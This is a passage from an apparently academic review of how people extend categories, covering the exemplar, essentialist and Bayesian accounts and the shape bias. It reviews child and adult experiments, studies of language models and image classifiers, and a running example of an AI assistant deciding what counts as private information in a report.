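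| Personal phone number (private) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.027 |
| Medical result (private) | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.027 |
| Reception number (private) | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0.300 |
| Postal address (not private) | No | No | No | No | 0.300 |

Under the exemplar rule, remembering the reception number raises the probability that the user will judge the switchboard number private from 17% to 55%. If the user instead compares the switchboard number with the average private item, the same memory raises the probability only from 6% to 11%. These figures depend on the chosen features and on the value of 0.3, but they show that a single precedent can matter much more on the exemplar account.

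Thibaut and Gelaes (2006) propose in *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* that similar past cases can influence people's decisions about new items even when they have a perfect rule available. A user who has stated a clear rule, such as "published numbers can stay in", might therefore still hesitate to put the switchboard number back if they remember the stalker.

Similarity to remembered cases won't explain every acceptance. Some students in Conaway and Kurtz's study extended a category to items that were closer to the other category's members. Some users may likewise accept a removal because it continues a pattern they see in their examples, even if they remember no similar case.

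Researchers could test the prediction by telling half the users about the reception number and the other half about a stalker who found an employee through a home address. The assistant would then remove the switchboard number and give both groups the same reason. The exemplar account predicts clearly higher acceptance in the first group, while the prototype account predicts only a small difference.

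## The essentialist account: a hidden nature shared by all members

Whales look like fish, fool's gold looks like gold, and glass snakes are lizards that most people would take for snakes. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, use these cases to show that a thing's category can conflict with its appearance. A prototype or exemplar rule classifies them correctly only if it already gives a lot of weight to features that are hard to see. The essentialist account explains why people might give those features so much weight.

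Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. People can believe this without knowing what that nature is. In *Insides and essences*, Gelman and Wellman (1991) quote the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony's suggestion that adults "act as if their concepts contain essence placeholders". In *Childhood Essentialism*, a 2025 review, Susan Gelman adds that people take the hidden nature to be internal and to cause other features.

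The essentialist account is a claim about how people think, and the belief it describes can be false. Gelman points out that the members of a species don't all share an identical inner property. Species are distinguished by which populations interbreed.

If people think this way, they treat visible features as clues. Stripes suggest that an animal is a tiger, but a tiger painted black is still a tiger. Once people conclude that an animal is a tiger, they expect it to have the other hidden properties of tigers, including ones they have never heard of. On the prototype account, by contrast, painting the tiger makes it a somewhat weaker member of the category.

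The essentialist account is less exact than Nosofsky's formulas. Linda Smith, in *Emerging Ideas About Categories*, describes essentialism as one of several "naive theory" accounts, which explain categories through people's beliefs about what causes what. She objects that researchers haven't agreed on what such a theory contains. These accounts also don't explain how someone recognizes a bird on sight, or why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin.

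### The raccoon and the coffeepot

In a transformation task, someone changes a thing to look or act like another kind of thing, and participants say what it is now. The best-known examples come from the psychologist Frank Keil (1989). In his stories, surgery and dye make one animal look like another, such as a raccoon that ends up looking like a skunk, without changing its insides. Gelman and Wellman report that preschoolers tended to say that the animal had changed kind. Second graders (about seven or eight years old) said that it only looked different.

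Keil also described an animal that looked exactly like a skunk but had a raccoon's heart, bones and parents. The youngest children called it a skunk. According to Gelman and Markman, children didn't treat an animal's insides as an important criterion until about second grade.

Keil also told older children about altered artifacts, such as a coffeepot that someone rebuilds as a bird feeder, and they generally accepted that it was now a bird feeder. This is the main evidence from his studies that people essentialize some categories and not others.

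Younger children also deny that some transformations change what an animal is. Gelman reports that by age four or five, children deny that a porcupine made to look like a cactus has become a cactus. Preschoolers may therefore already believe that an animal has a lasting identity, even if they don't know what distinguishes two similar mammals.

Some things are not clearly like either the raccoon or the coffeepot. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) reports a transformation study in which 189 children and adults judged foods differently from other things. Older participants also distinguished natural foods from processed ones. Bread comes from a plant but is also a product, so people may decide what a food is in more than one way.

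Smith notes that critics have objected that such stories are strange. Researchers use them because a real animal's appearance and insides normally go together, which makes it hard to tell which one people rely on. Armstrong's concern about AI systems involves the same kind of case, in which features that used to occur together no longer do.

### A blackbird that looks like a bat

Keil asked children to decide what an animal was, whereas Gelman and Markman told children what it was and asked what else was true of it.

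They made 20 sets of three pictures. One set contained a flamingo, a bat and a blackbird drawn to look like the bat. On average, adults rated the similarity of the look-alikes at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 2.46 for the two members of the same category. In a preliminary study, 20 undergraduates read, for example, that the flamingo's heart had only a right aortic arch and the bat's only a left one, and then had to say which the blackbird had. They chose the answer that matched the category 86% of the time.

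The children were four years old and learned simpler facts. For example, the experimenter said that a tropical fish breathes underwater and a dolphin comes up for air. She showed them a shark that looked like the dolphin, called it a "fish", and asked how it breathed. When the name and the appearance conflicted, 19 children followed the name 68% of the time. In a repeat with slightly different instructions, another 18 children did so 73% of the time. None of the 37 children consistently went by appearance.

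Appearance still mattered. When a third group heard the shark called a "dolphin", so that its name matched its looks, the children gave the expected answer 88% of the time. Children who saw only the third picture and learned no facts about the other two scored 53%, about what they would get by guessing.

The children also didn't apply every fact to everything with the same name. Another group, asked about properties that depend on appearance, such as weight, followed the name only 49% of the time. Children in this group differed widely, though. Four of the 20 consistently followed the name anyway, and some said that a large fish weighs the same as a small one because both are fish.

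Gelman and Markman observed how children respond when someone else extends a category to an unusual case. The experimenter gave surprising names to several pictures, including a squirrel with ears like a rabbit's. Some children remarked on the mismatch or mildly objected, but most accepted the names.

### Insides, origins and boundaries

Gelman and Wellman suspected that Keil's questions were too hard for preschoolers, because choosing between two identities for an altered animal can puzzle even philosophers. They asked 31 children aged four to six simpler questions, such as whether a dog is still a dog if you take out its blood and bones, and whether it is still a dog if you take off its fur.

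For seven things whose insides are important, including a turtle, an egg and a car, the children said 72% of the time that removing the insides changed what the thing was, and 35% of the time that removing the outside did. For containers such as a jar, the figures were 17% and 28%. The difference for the seven things was larger when the children were asked whether the thing would still work, for example whether a dog could still bark. They said no 92% of the time when the insides were removed and 29% of the time when the outside was removed.

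This isn't strong evidence of a belief in essences. The dog lost either its blood and bones or only its fur, and the car lost either its motor or its paint. Children could have answered as they did because they thought a broken thing is no longer the same thing.

Gelman and Wellman's study of upbringing avoids this problem. They told 25 children aged four and five about young animals that grew up with another species. Edith, for instance, was a cow who lived among pigs from birth and never saw another cow. The children predicted 67% of the time that the adult animal would have its own species' physical features, such as a cow's straight tail. They were even more likely to predict its own species' behavior, such as mooing.

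Many of the children apparently expected the animals to develop features that they didn't have yet, and weren't just reporting what they associated with the word "cow". When the researchers asked 12 other children about the newborn animals, those children said the newborns had the same physical features only 40% of the time.

Children reasoned similarly about seeds, but at a slightly later age. They heard about a seed that came from a watermelon and grew in a cornfield, and said what would grow from it. Those aged about five answered according to the seed's origin on 6 of 7 questions. The younger four-year-olds averaged 4.2, close to chance, because seven of the 12 nearly always went by the seed's origin and the other five nearly always went by where it grew.

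Another sign of essentialism is the belief that a category has an objective boundary, one that people can't change by agreement. In 2009 Marjorie Rhodes and Gelman studied this belief in 435 people aged 5 to 18. In Gelman's summary of the task, a character from far away and all his friends say that a cat and a dog are the same kind of animal, and the child has to say whether they could be right. Even young children tended to treat animal categories as facts of nature and artifact categories as more open to convention. Answers about groups of people varied with age and community.

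The difference between animals and artifacts also affects what children infer. In *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, Gelman (1988) taught children, for example, that an apple has pectin inside, then asked whether other apples, a banana or a stereo did too. Her later review reports that by second grade, children distinguish between animals and artifacts in such inferences.

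### Being told the category, and having to find it

Preschoolers relied on appearance in Keil's task but often disregarded it in Gelman and Markman's. Gelman treats this as a general asymmetry in which young children reason well about hidden properties when a trusted adult tells them what something is, but usually fall back on surface features such as shape when they have to categorize it themselves. Unless an adult names an ambiguous item for them, children have to weigh conflicting clues to categorize it, often without the necessary knowledge.

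Much of the evidence for essentialism in young children therefore concerns what they infer from a category that someone else has assigned, so it is weaker evidence of how they would extend the category to a new case. It is more relevant to how people reason after accepting an AI system's answer, because it suggests that accepting a name can change what people believe about a thing's other properties. If an assistant convinces someone that a mushroom is a death cap, that person will probably expect it to be poisonous even if it looks edible.

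### Whether a shared name is just another resemblance

Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues have a simpler explanation for Gelman and Markman's results. Young children may treat the word "bird" as one more feature of the picture, like its color. Two pictures with the same name would then have more in common, and children would base their answers on this overall similarity without thinking about kinds. In support, *Conceptual influences on induction* (Sloutsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) cites findings that young children, unlike adults, see two things as more alike when they have the same name.

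Some of the earlier results are hard to explain this way. When Gelman and Markman used different words for the two members, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", four- and five-year-olds still followed the category 63% of the time, which is above chance. If a shared name simply added to similarity, it should also have influenced answers about weight, but on average it didn't. In the seed stories, children heard both "watermelon" and "cornfield", so they could not work out what would grow by matching words.

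To remove names from the test, Sloutsky, Heidi Kloos and Anna Fisher (2007) taught four- and five-year-olds about two kinds of imaginary bug-like creatures, ziblets and flurps. Ziblets had more fingers on their wings than buttons on their bodies, and flurps had more buttons than fingers. Otherwise, a ziblet could look just like a flurp. The children then learned a hidden property of one creature and chose which of two others shared it, one of the same kind or one that looked similar. The experimenter named neither. Although the children had learned to tell the kinds apart, they mostly chose the look-alike.

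Gelman and Natalie Davidson (2013) replied with seven experiments and 344 participants. They argued that the original experiment gave children no reason to think ziblets and flurps were importantly different kinds. When they repeated it, children chose the creature of the same kind 27.5% of the time. In a new version, ziblets were animals that ate grapes and flurps were machines that used electricity, and markings on their antennae represented eyes or bolts. Children chose by kind 78% of the time in this version. When both were animals, they did so 66% of the time, which was not reliably above chance.

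Sloutsky and colleagues noticed that the new version had also replaced the difficult rule about fingers and buttons with a single visible marking, and had shown the two kinds side by side. They tested the effects of these changes separately from the effect of the information about what the creatures were. The table combines both laboratories' results for four- and five-year-olds. Chance is 50%.

| What children learned about the two kinds | Visible marking, kinds shown side by side | Compare numbers of fingers and buttons |
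|---|---|---|
| One is an animal, the other a machine | 78% (Gelman and Davidson) | 27% (Sloutsky and colleagues) |
| Little beyond the rule for telling them apart | 66% (Sloutsky and colleagues) | 27.5% (Gelman and Davidson) |

Making the rule easier to see had a large effect, while information about the creatures' nature had little. The children were capable of using the difficult rule. When Sloutsky and colleagues taught 15 children to use it directly to infer hidden properties, the children were right 92% of the time.

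These results seriously weaken Gelman and Davidson's argument, because children who saw a visible marking could have just chosen the creature with the same marking. However, the results don't show that preschoolers lack essentialist beliefs about real animals. Gelman replies that the creatures were unlike natural kinds and that the rule about fingers and buttons was unfamiliar and demanding. The results also don't show that a name is only a feature, since the experimenters didn't use names in the final test.

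The evidence on familiar categories is mixed. In *Inductive generalization with familiar categories* (2015), Godwin and Fisher tested three- to five-year-olds. The youngest children didn't ignore tempting look-alikes, contrary to what Gelman's side would predict. But no age group preferred the look-alikes to members of the same category, as Sloutsky's side would have expected them to.

Smith doubts that more experiments of this kind can settle the dispute between essentialists and those who think general processes such as memory, attention and similarity explain all categorization. Essentialists claim only that these processes leave something unexplained, so whenever a similarity model accounts for one finding, they can point to another.

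The two sides disagree much less about adults, who are the more relevant group for judging most AI systems. Even with the difficult rule, the adults in Sloutsky and colleagues' experiments chose by kind 93% of the time when the kinds were animals and machines, and 73% when both were animals. Seven-year-olds were in transition. For adults, then, membership seems to matter more when the difference between two categories is deeper.

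### Accepting surprises and rejecting look-alikes

If people apply essentialist beliefs to an AI system's extensions of a category, they should accept or reject each one according to whether they think the new case has the category's hidden nature, even when its appearance suggests the opposite. People could believe a wildlife app that calls a legless animal a lizard, provided the app explains the animal's ancestry. Explaining a stool's origins should do much less to persuade them that it is a table, because people don't usually think tables have a hidden nature.

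The account also bears on whether acceptance should fall gradually or sharply as cases become less typical. In *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, Diesendruck and Gelman had 42 adults rate 293 animals and artifacts on either typicality or membership. For animals but not artifacts, people tended to give more absolute answers about membership than about typicality, saying that an item definitely was or wasn't a member. Acceptance of an AI system's decisions might therefore fall sharply at the edge of "bird" but gradually at the edge of "furniture".

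None of these studies asked people to judge an AI system's decision. The children who accepted the squirrel with a rabbit's ears are the closest case, but they were deferring to an adult who gave no reasons. In Ronfard and colleagues' study, children's acceptance of badly fitting labels seemed to fade within weeks. A causal explanation might make acceptance last longer, but researchers would have to test that.

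Relying on such explanations also carries a risk. If people believe in a hidden nature without knowing what it is, they have little to check an explanation against. They might accept a false extension because the system gives a plausible account of that nature.

"Private information" isn't a natural kind like "tiger", so the user in the running example may not essentialize it. A version of Rhodes and Gelman's question could help to find out: if everyone at another company agreed that home addresses aren't private, could they be right? A user who says yes is treating the category as a convention. A user who says no may believe that something makes an address private regardless of what people agree, perhaps without being able to say what.

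Suppose the second user believes that information is private because it could expose someone to harm. The assistant could remove the running route and a home address rewritten as map coordinates, which look nothing like the user's examples. It could also remove the company's switchboard number and an invented number on a sample form, which look very much like a personal phone number. The essentialist account predicts that this user will accept the first two removals once the assistant explains the danger, but will object to the other two. The user who sees privacy as a convention should care less about the explanation and more about what the company's rules list as private.

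## The Bayesian account: what the choice of examples reveals

Suppose someone hears a speaker of another language call three different dalmatians "feps". The word could mean "dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". Most people will guess "dalmatian", because a speaker who meant "dog" would probably have used the word for another breed at least once.

On the Bayesian account, people extend a category partly by considering how someone chose the examples. The prototype and exemplar rules use only the examples' features, so they give the same answer however the examples were chosen. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths set out the Bayesian account in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001). It is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives.

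### From candidate categories to a probability

The learner starts with a list of candidate categories. For each candidate *h* and a set X of *n* examples, the model uses four quantities:

- Prior: p(h), how plausible the candidate is before any examples
- Likelihood: p(X | h) = 1 / size(h)ⁿ if *h* contains every example, and 0 if it doesn't
- Posterior: p(h | X) = p(X | h) · p(h), divided by the sum of the same product over all candidates
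- Probability that a new item belongs: the sum of p(h | X) over all candidates that contain the item

The likelihood rests on the assumption that each example is a random draw from the category itself. Each member of a 50-member category then has a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn, compared with 1 in 7 for a 7-member category. Xu and Tenenbaum, in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), call the result the size principle. When two categories both contain all the examples, each new example raises the probability of the smaller category relative to the larger one.

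Tenenbaum's number game shows how fast this happens. A category contains some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the learner sees a few of them, such as 2, 16 and 4. The range includes 7 powers of two, counting 1, and 50 even numbers. After one example, the likelihood ratio favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/7, or about 7 to 1. After three examples, the ratio is (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1.

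The learner combines these ratios with the priors. Suppose there are only three candidates: even numbers (with a prior of 60%), numbers from 1 to 20 (30%), and powers of two (10%). The table shows the probability that each of four other numbers belongs to the category.

| New number | Candidates that contain it | After seeing 2 | After seeing 2, 16 and 4 | If the learner picked 2, 16 and 4 at random |
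|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Even numbers, powers of two | 64% | 89% | 70% |
| 10 | Even numbers, 1 to 20 | 65% | 13% | 90% |
| 17 | 1 to 20 | 36% | 11% | 30% |
| 70 | Even numbers | 29% | 1% | 60% |

In the last column, the learner picked three numbers at random from 1 to 100, rather than seeing examples drawn from the category, asked whether each belonged, and heard "yes" every time. The chance of picking those three numbers is the same whatever the category is, so the 364-to-1 advantage disappears. The answers still rule out any candidate that lacks 2, 4 or 16, but they don't favor small candidates over large ones, so the relative probabilities of the remaining candidates depend only on their priors.

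The size principle can't work without priors. The set that contains only 2, 4 and 16 is even smaller than the set of powers of two, so the likelihood favors it by about 13 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who found every possible set equally plausible would always prefer the set containing only the examples, and so would never extend a category to anything new. So someone has to supply the candidate sets and their priors, much as someone has to supply the features and weights in the prototype account.

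The model can produce both gradual and sharp boundaries. After one example, several candidates share the probability, so new items range from likely to unlikely. After a few more, one candidate may have nearly all the probability, so the answers are close to yes or no. In Tenenbaum's experiments with the number game, people who saw only 16 spread their guesses widely. Those who saw 16, 8, 2 and 64 accepted the other powers of two and little else, while those who saw 16, 23, 19 and 20 accepted numbers near 20.

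### Three dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle with the word-extension task in which participants help a puppet find the other "feps" among 24 objects. In one experiment, 22 students chose from photographs. In another, an experimenter showed toys to 36 children aged three and four and asked about ten of the toys, one by one. The table gives the percentage of items that participants accepted. Its examples are animals, but the percentages also cover vegetables and vehicles.

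| Examples of a "fep" | Adults: other breeds of dog | Adults: other animals | Children: other breeds of dog | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of the same breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Adults and children who saw a new word applied to three dogs of one breed were much less willing to extend it to other breeds than those who saw it applied to only one dog. Psychologists call this the suspicious-coincidence effect. The children who saw one toy dog heard its name three times, so both groups of children heard the word equally often. A learner who only tracked how reliably the word accompanied a dog's features would have had no reason to narrow its meaning.

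Xu and Tenenbaum built a set of candidate categories from people's similarity ratings, because dogs, unlike numbers, have no countable set of candidates. A clustering program grouped the most similar objects first and then joined the groups into larger ones, and each group became a candidate. The researchers measured a group's size by the average dissimilarity of its members. A group had a higher prior if it stood out clearly from the next larger one. The researchers could also raise the prior for everyday categories such as "dog" by whatever amount best fit people's answers.

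*Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) works through an example in which the model gives a 71% chance that a word used for one Labrador also applies to a terrier, but a 12% chance if the word has been used for three Labradors.

### Seeing the examples side by side

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that people narrow a word's meaning for a simpler reason. When three dalmatians appear side by side, people can compare them and notice the details they share, and they may then look for those details in the other pictures. Outside a laboratory, people usually see examples of a word at different times.

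When Spencer and colleagues showed the examples together, 19 adults extended the word to 48% of the other breeds (or the equivalent vegetables and vehicles) after one example and 11% after three. They then showed another 20 adults the three examples one at a time, for a second each, in a repeating sequence. The effect reversed, and these adults extended the word to 31% after one example and 53% after three.

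In a further experiment, 19 adults saw six examples in sequence and still extended the word to 52% of the other breeds. This is a serious problem for the size principle, which implies that if there were four times as many dogs as dalmatians, three dalmatians would favor the narrow meaning by 64 to 1 and six by 4,096 to 1.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two laboratories had also presented the examples in different orders. Xu and Tenenbaum showed adults the single examples first, whereas Spencer and colleagues began their sequential experiments with the sets of three. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments, with 50 people in each, that varied the order, the timing and other details.

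The order of the examples made the largest difference by far. When the single examples came first, people narrowed the meaning in all six experiments, by 1.10 to 1.43 standard deviations, whether the examples appeared together or in sequence. When the sets of three came first, the effect disappeared or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three green peppers treated the next one as a fourth example. But using a new word for the single pepper made no difference, which is surprising if people were keeping track of what each word meant.

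Spencer and colleagues' own supplementary experiments support the point about order. The researchers showed the examples together but put the sets of three first, and the gap shrank to 25% versus 17% in one experiment and 16% versus 11% in the other.

Order doesn't explain everything, though. The adults who extended the word to 53% of the other breeds saw the sets of three first, before any single example could influence them. Caplan reanalyzed Lewis and Frank's data using only the first block of trials, which removes the influence of earlier ones. More examples still led to narrower meanings, and showing examples in sequence led to broader ones, with each effect holding regardless of the other.

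Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) avoided the problem of order by assigning 511 people to separate conditions. In this unpublished study, three examples narrowed the meaning whether they appeared together or in sequence, and whether they were identical or distinct. The number of examples therefore seems to matter, but the size principle can't explain the effect of timing.

Caplan proposes a model that produces both effects without comparing candidate categories. The learner notices some of an example's features, more often the prominent ones, and builds a single meaning from them. If three dalmatians are shown together, the learner has three chances to notice the spots, which are then likely to become part of the meaning. If the dalmatians appear in sequence, the first one largely fixes the meaning, and the learner revises it only if a later example doesn't fit. A later paper, *Learning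 words in space and time*, compares models of the effect and describes a model of moment-by-moment mental processes that reproduces both the original finding and its reversal.

These models may be compatible with the Bayesian one. Xu and Tenenbaum said their model describes what a sensible learner would conclude, and did not claim that people carry out the calculation. People might reach roughly the right conclusion through attention and memory, but miss it when a task makes the examples hard to compare.

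### What children already know

The Bayesian model also predicts that children who know more categories should narrow a word's meaning more, since a child who has no category narrower than "dog" can't conclude that a word means "Labrador". Jenkins and colleagues tested this by repeating Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment with 41 children aged three and a half to five, whose parents filled in a survey of the categories each child knew.

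The result was the opposite of the prediction. Children who knew fewer categories extended the word to 26% of the other breeds after one example and to none after three. Those who knew more showed no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers put ribbons on two of the three toys so that children would see them as separate objects. The less knowledgeable children again narrowed the meaning, with acceptance falling from 26% after one example to 6% after three. Among the more knowledgeable children, acceptance rose from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

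Jenkins and colleagues then ran the Bayesian model with each child's reported categories. It predicted a strong positive relationship between knowledge and narrowing, with an average correlation of 0.82. Adjusting the extra weight on everyday categories didn't make the model fit.

This evidence counts against the model's account of development, but the groups were small. Splitting 41 children by knowledge and by condition leaves about ten in each group, and the second experiment reused the one-example children from the first. Adults, who know more categories than any of these children, do narrow their generalizations. Knowledge would therefore have to weaken the effect during part of childhood, and the effect would have to return later.

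### Who chose the examples, and which ones

The clearest test of the account is to keep the examples the same and change who picks them. In another study by Xu and Tenenbaum, people learned a word from three objects of the same narrow type. For some participants, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. The others saw the teacher name one object, then chose two more themselves and learned that both were correct. On the Bayesian account, a learner's own choices shouldn't count as evidence for a narrow meaning, because the learner made them without knowing the word's meaning.

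As predicted, people extended the word more broadly when they had chosen the examples themselves. But the study included only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the study five times, four online and one in person. All five results went in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant.

Combining these results with the original ones gives an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 for the original adults. The combined effect means that choosing the examples multiplied people's odds of extending the word broadly by about 2.6, while the original figure implies about 15. The original estimate was so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

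Lewis and Frank also had to exclude many participants, including 153 of the 500 they recruited for the largest experiment. Sixty-three of those 153 had been free to choose an object and picked one of a different type. Some of them may have had a broad meaning in mind, so excluding them could have made the effect look smaller than it is.

The teacher effect is small, but it matters because side-by-side comparison can't easily explain it. Both groups ended up looking at the same three objects, and Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that memory and perception don't straightforwardly explain the difference.

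Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found a related effect in children. When a teacher demonstrated one function of a toy, children took the lack of further demonstrations as evidence that it had no others. They explored the toy less, and were less likely to discover its other functions, than children who had seen the same function outside a lesson. Learners can therefore draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out as well as from what the teacher includes.

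An unusual example can also be informative. Someone teaching the word "fish" probably won't start with a blowfish. *The blowfish effect* (Emberson, Loncar and colleagues, 2019) reported that adults and four- to five-year-olds gave a word a narrower meaning when its example was an atypical member of a category. This effect was about as strong as the suspicious-coincidence effect and independent of it.

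The formula 1/size(h)ⁿ can't produce this result, because it treats every member of a category as equally likely to serve as an example. A modified model could assume that speakers prefer typical members. Suppose a speaker teaching "fish" would choose a trout one time in 5 and a blowfish one time in 500, while a speaker teaching "trout" or "blowfish" would always choose that fish. One trout then favors the narrow meaning by only 5 to 1, but one blowfish favors it by 500 to 1. Typicality affects extension in this model, as it does in the prototype account, but here it does so because it is evidence of what the speaker had in mind.

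### Whether language models notice the coincidence

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave five language models the number game and a similar game with cities. Austin, Dallas and Houston are all US cities, but someone with US cities in mind would be unlikely to name three from Texas. When the models answered directly, they showed little preference for the smaller category, such as Texas cities. They behaved more like people when the researchers gave them the possible categories or had them reason through the possibilities first.

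Models also scored higher on Ogata and colleagues' picture puzzles when they were told what kinds of concept to consider. In both cases, the models seem to have had much more trouble finding or using the right list of candidates than choosing from a list they were given.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) also used the number game in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*. People switched between mathematical rules and numerical closeness, as Tenenbaum's participants had with powers of two and numbers near 20. The models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples than people did before generalizing.

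The *CogGym* trial with the numbers 15, 39 and 35 fits this description. AI models extended the set to 41 because it is odd, while most people didn't. The size principle offers one explanation for the people's answers, if the possible numbers run from 1 to 100. There are 50 odd numbers but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so three examples favor that range over "odd numbers" by 8 to 1, and 41 lies just outside it. But the examples also favor a range from 10 to 45, which includes 41, over "odd numbers" by about 2.7 to 1. We can't tell from eleven people's answers to one question which ranges they considered.

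The two 2025 studies tested models that are now much weaker than the best ones. The more recent *CogGym* trial was hand-picked, but it shows that some current models can still favor a rule that most people didn't apply.

### When the user is the teacher

If people judge an AI system's extensions in this way, their acceptance should depend on how they think the system got its examples. They should object to a broad extension if they think someone chose the examples to teach the category, and accept it more readily if they think the examples came up by chance.

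The assistant that has to keep private information out of a report could get its three examples in either of two ways. The user might write down a home address, a personal phone number and a medical result to explain what "private" means. Or the assistant might pick three details at random from its source files, ask whether each is private, and be told that all three are.

Suppose the files contain 100 specific details about people and organizations, and the four possible meanings from the start of the report are equally plausible at first. The table shows how probable each meaning becomes, based on invented counts of how many details fit it.

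| Possible meaning of "private information" | Details that fit | If the user chose the examples | If the assistant picked them at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses, phone numbers and medical results, whoever they belong to | 20 | 27% | 25% |
| Facts about an individual that a stranger could misuse | 30 | 8% | 25% |
| The kind of entry found in an employer's personnel file | 15 | 65% | 25% |
| Any specific detail about a person or an organization | 100 | 0.2% | 25% |

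The company's switchboard number is private under the first and last meanings, and the running route is private under the second and last. If the assistant chose the examples, removing either one has a 50% chance of being right. If the user chose them, the chance falls to 27% for the switchboard number and 8% for the route. An assistant that ignored who chose the examples would treat the two situations alike and might remove too much in the first.

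The low figure for the route depends on the equal priors. Someone who was already 90% sure that "private" means open to misuse, and thought the other three meanings equally likely, would still be about 70% sure after seeing the examples the user chose. That person would probably accept the route's removal.

The calculation best describes someone who has to work out what the user meant, such as a colleague who approves the report. The user already has at least a rough meaning in mind. But a user who chose the examples carefully may expect the assistant to notice what the examples leave out. Such a user may object if the assistant removes the switchboard number, because none of the examples concerned an organization.

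The experiments with teachers measured only how learners themselves extended a word, so the effect may not carry over to endorsement. If it does, and at the size Lewis and Frank estimated, it would be noticeable but far from decisive. For example, if 40% of colleagues accepted a broad removal when they knew the user had chosen the examples, about 64% would accept it when they knew the assistant had picked them. Lewis and Frank also cite evidence that people differ widely in how strongly they assume that someone drew the examples from the category, so two colleagues who know how the assistant got its examples could still disagree about the removal.

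## Shape, insides or purpose: which property decides when they conflict

None of the four accounts settles which properties matter. This makes little difference in most everyday cases, because the properties occur together. Something shaped like a cup usually holds liquid and was made for drinking. To find out which property people rely on, researchers have to use cases where the properties conflict.

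### Extending a new word by shape

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested this with toys in 1988. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the experiment. An experimenter showed a three-year-old a blue, U-shaped wooden toy about two inches square and called it a "dax". The experimenter then brought out seven more toys. Some had the same shape but were larger, smaller, or made of cloth or sponge. Others had the same size and texture but a different shape. The experimenter asked whether each one was a dax, and sometimes held up two and asked which was the dax.

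According to *Shape bias*, Macmillan's textbook illustration of the results, children most often gave the name to the toy with the same shape, even if its size or texture was different. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias.

Shape is a good guide to what many English nouns refer to. For example, it is the visible property that matters most in deciding what counts as a cup. One explanation of children's bias toward shape is that they notice this pattern as they learn the names of objects, and then pay attention to shape when they hear a new name. But when a new word names a nonsolid substance, young children tend to extend it by material, which suggests that the property they use depends on what sort of thing they think the word names.

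Children rely less on visible properties as they get older. Smith calls it incontestable that preschoolers often decide by what they can see, while older children use properties they remember or infer, as they did with Keil's raccoon stories. Psychologists disagree about whether this means that young children have a different kind of concept or just use different information.

### Shape and texture in image classifiers

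In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that neural networks trained to classify photographs relied on texture where people relied on shape. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an airplane with an elephant's skin. A viewer's shape-bias score is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People scored about 96%. Researchers still use this figure as the human reference, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026).

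In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report an average shape score of 88% for children aged four to six. Standard networks typically score between 20% and 40%. The high score for adults doesn't conflict with the shift away from visible properties, because this test only compares shape with texture, which is also visible.

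Lu and colleagues showed that training can change how strongly a network favors shape. They started with blurred, low-contrast images in weak color and gradually improved them, following measurements of how human vision develops from birth to age 25. A network trained only on sharp images had a shape bias of 34%. One version of the new training raised this to 70% and made the network slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs. Another version, tuned to favor shape, reached 90%. Most of the effect came from contrast. In a separate comparison, gradually improving the contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, while gradually reducing the blur alone produced 41%.

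*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image classifiers also shift markedly from texture toward shape when language guides their training. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks to label pictures correctly, to learn what pictures tend to look like, or to do both in varying proportions. Networks trained on both goals had a more humanlike shape bias than those trained on either alone.

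A network can get a higher shape-bias score without being better at recognizing shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which labels the network can choose from. When ordinary convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, could give any label they were trained on, they identified the shape in 4% of Geirhos's pictures and the texture in 21%. When they had to choose from the test's categories, they identified the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. These averages imply that the restriction raised shape bias from about 16% to about 40%.

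The pictures may exaggerate people's preference for shape as well. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Someone who can't recognize a texture will probably answer by shape, so part of the 96% may reflect textures that were hard to recognize. People may still prefer shape when both are clear, but this test doesn't measure precisely how much.

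Lu and colleagues also tested models on pictures in which the parts of a scene form a larger shape, such as buildings and trees arranged to outline an animal. GPT-4o reported the hidden shape in 15% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, compared with 36% for the network trained to favor shape. All three results are low for a task that people find easy. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old models, so their results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

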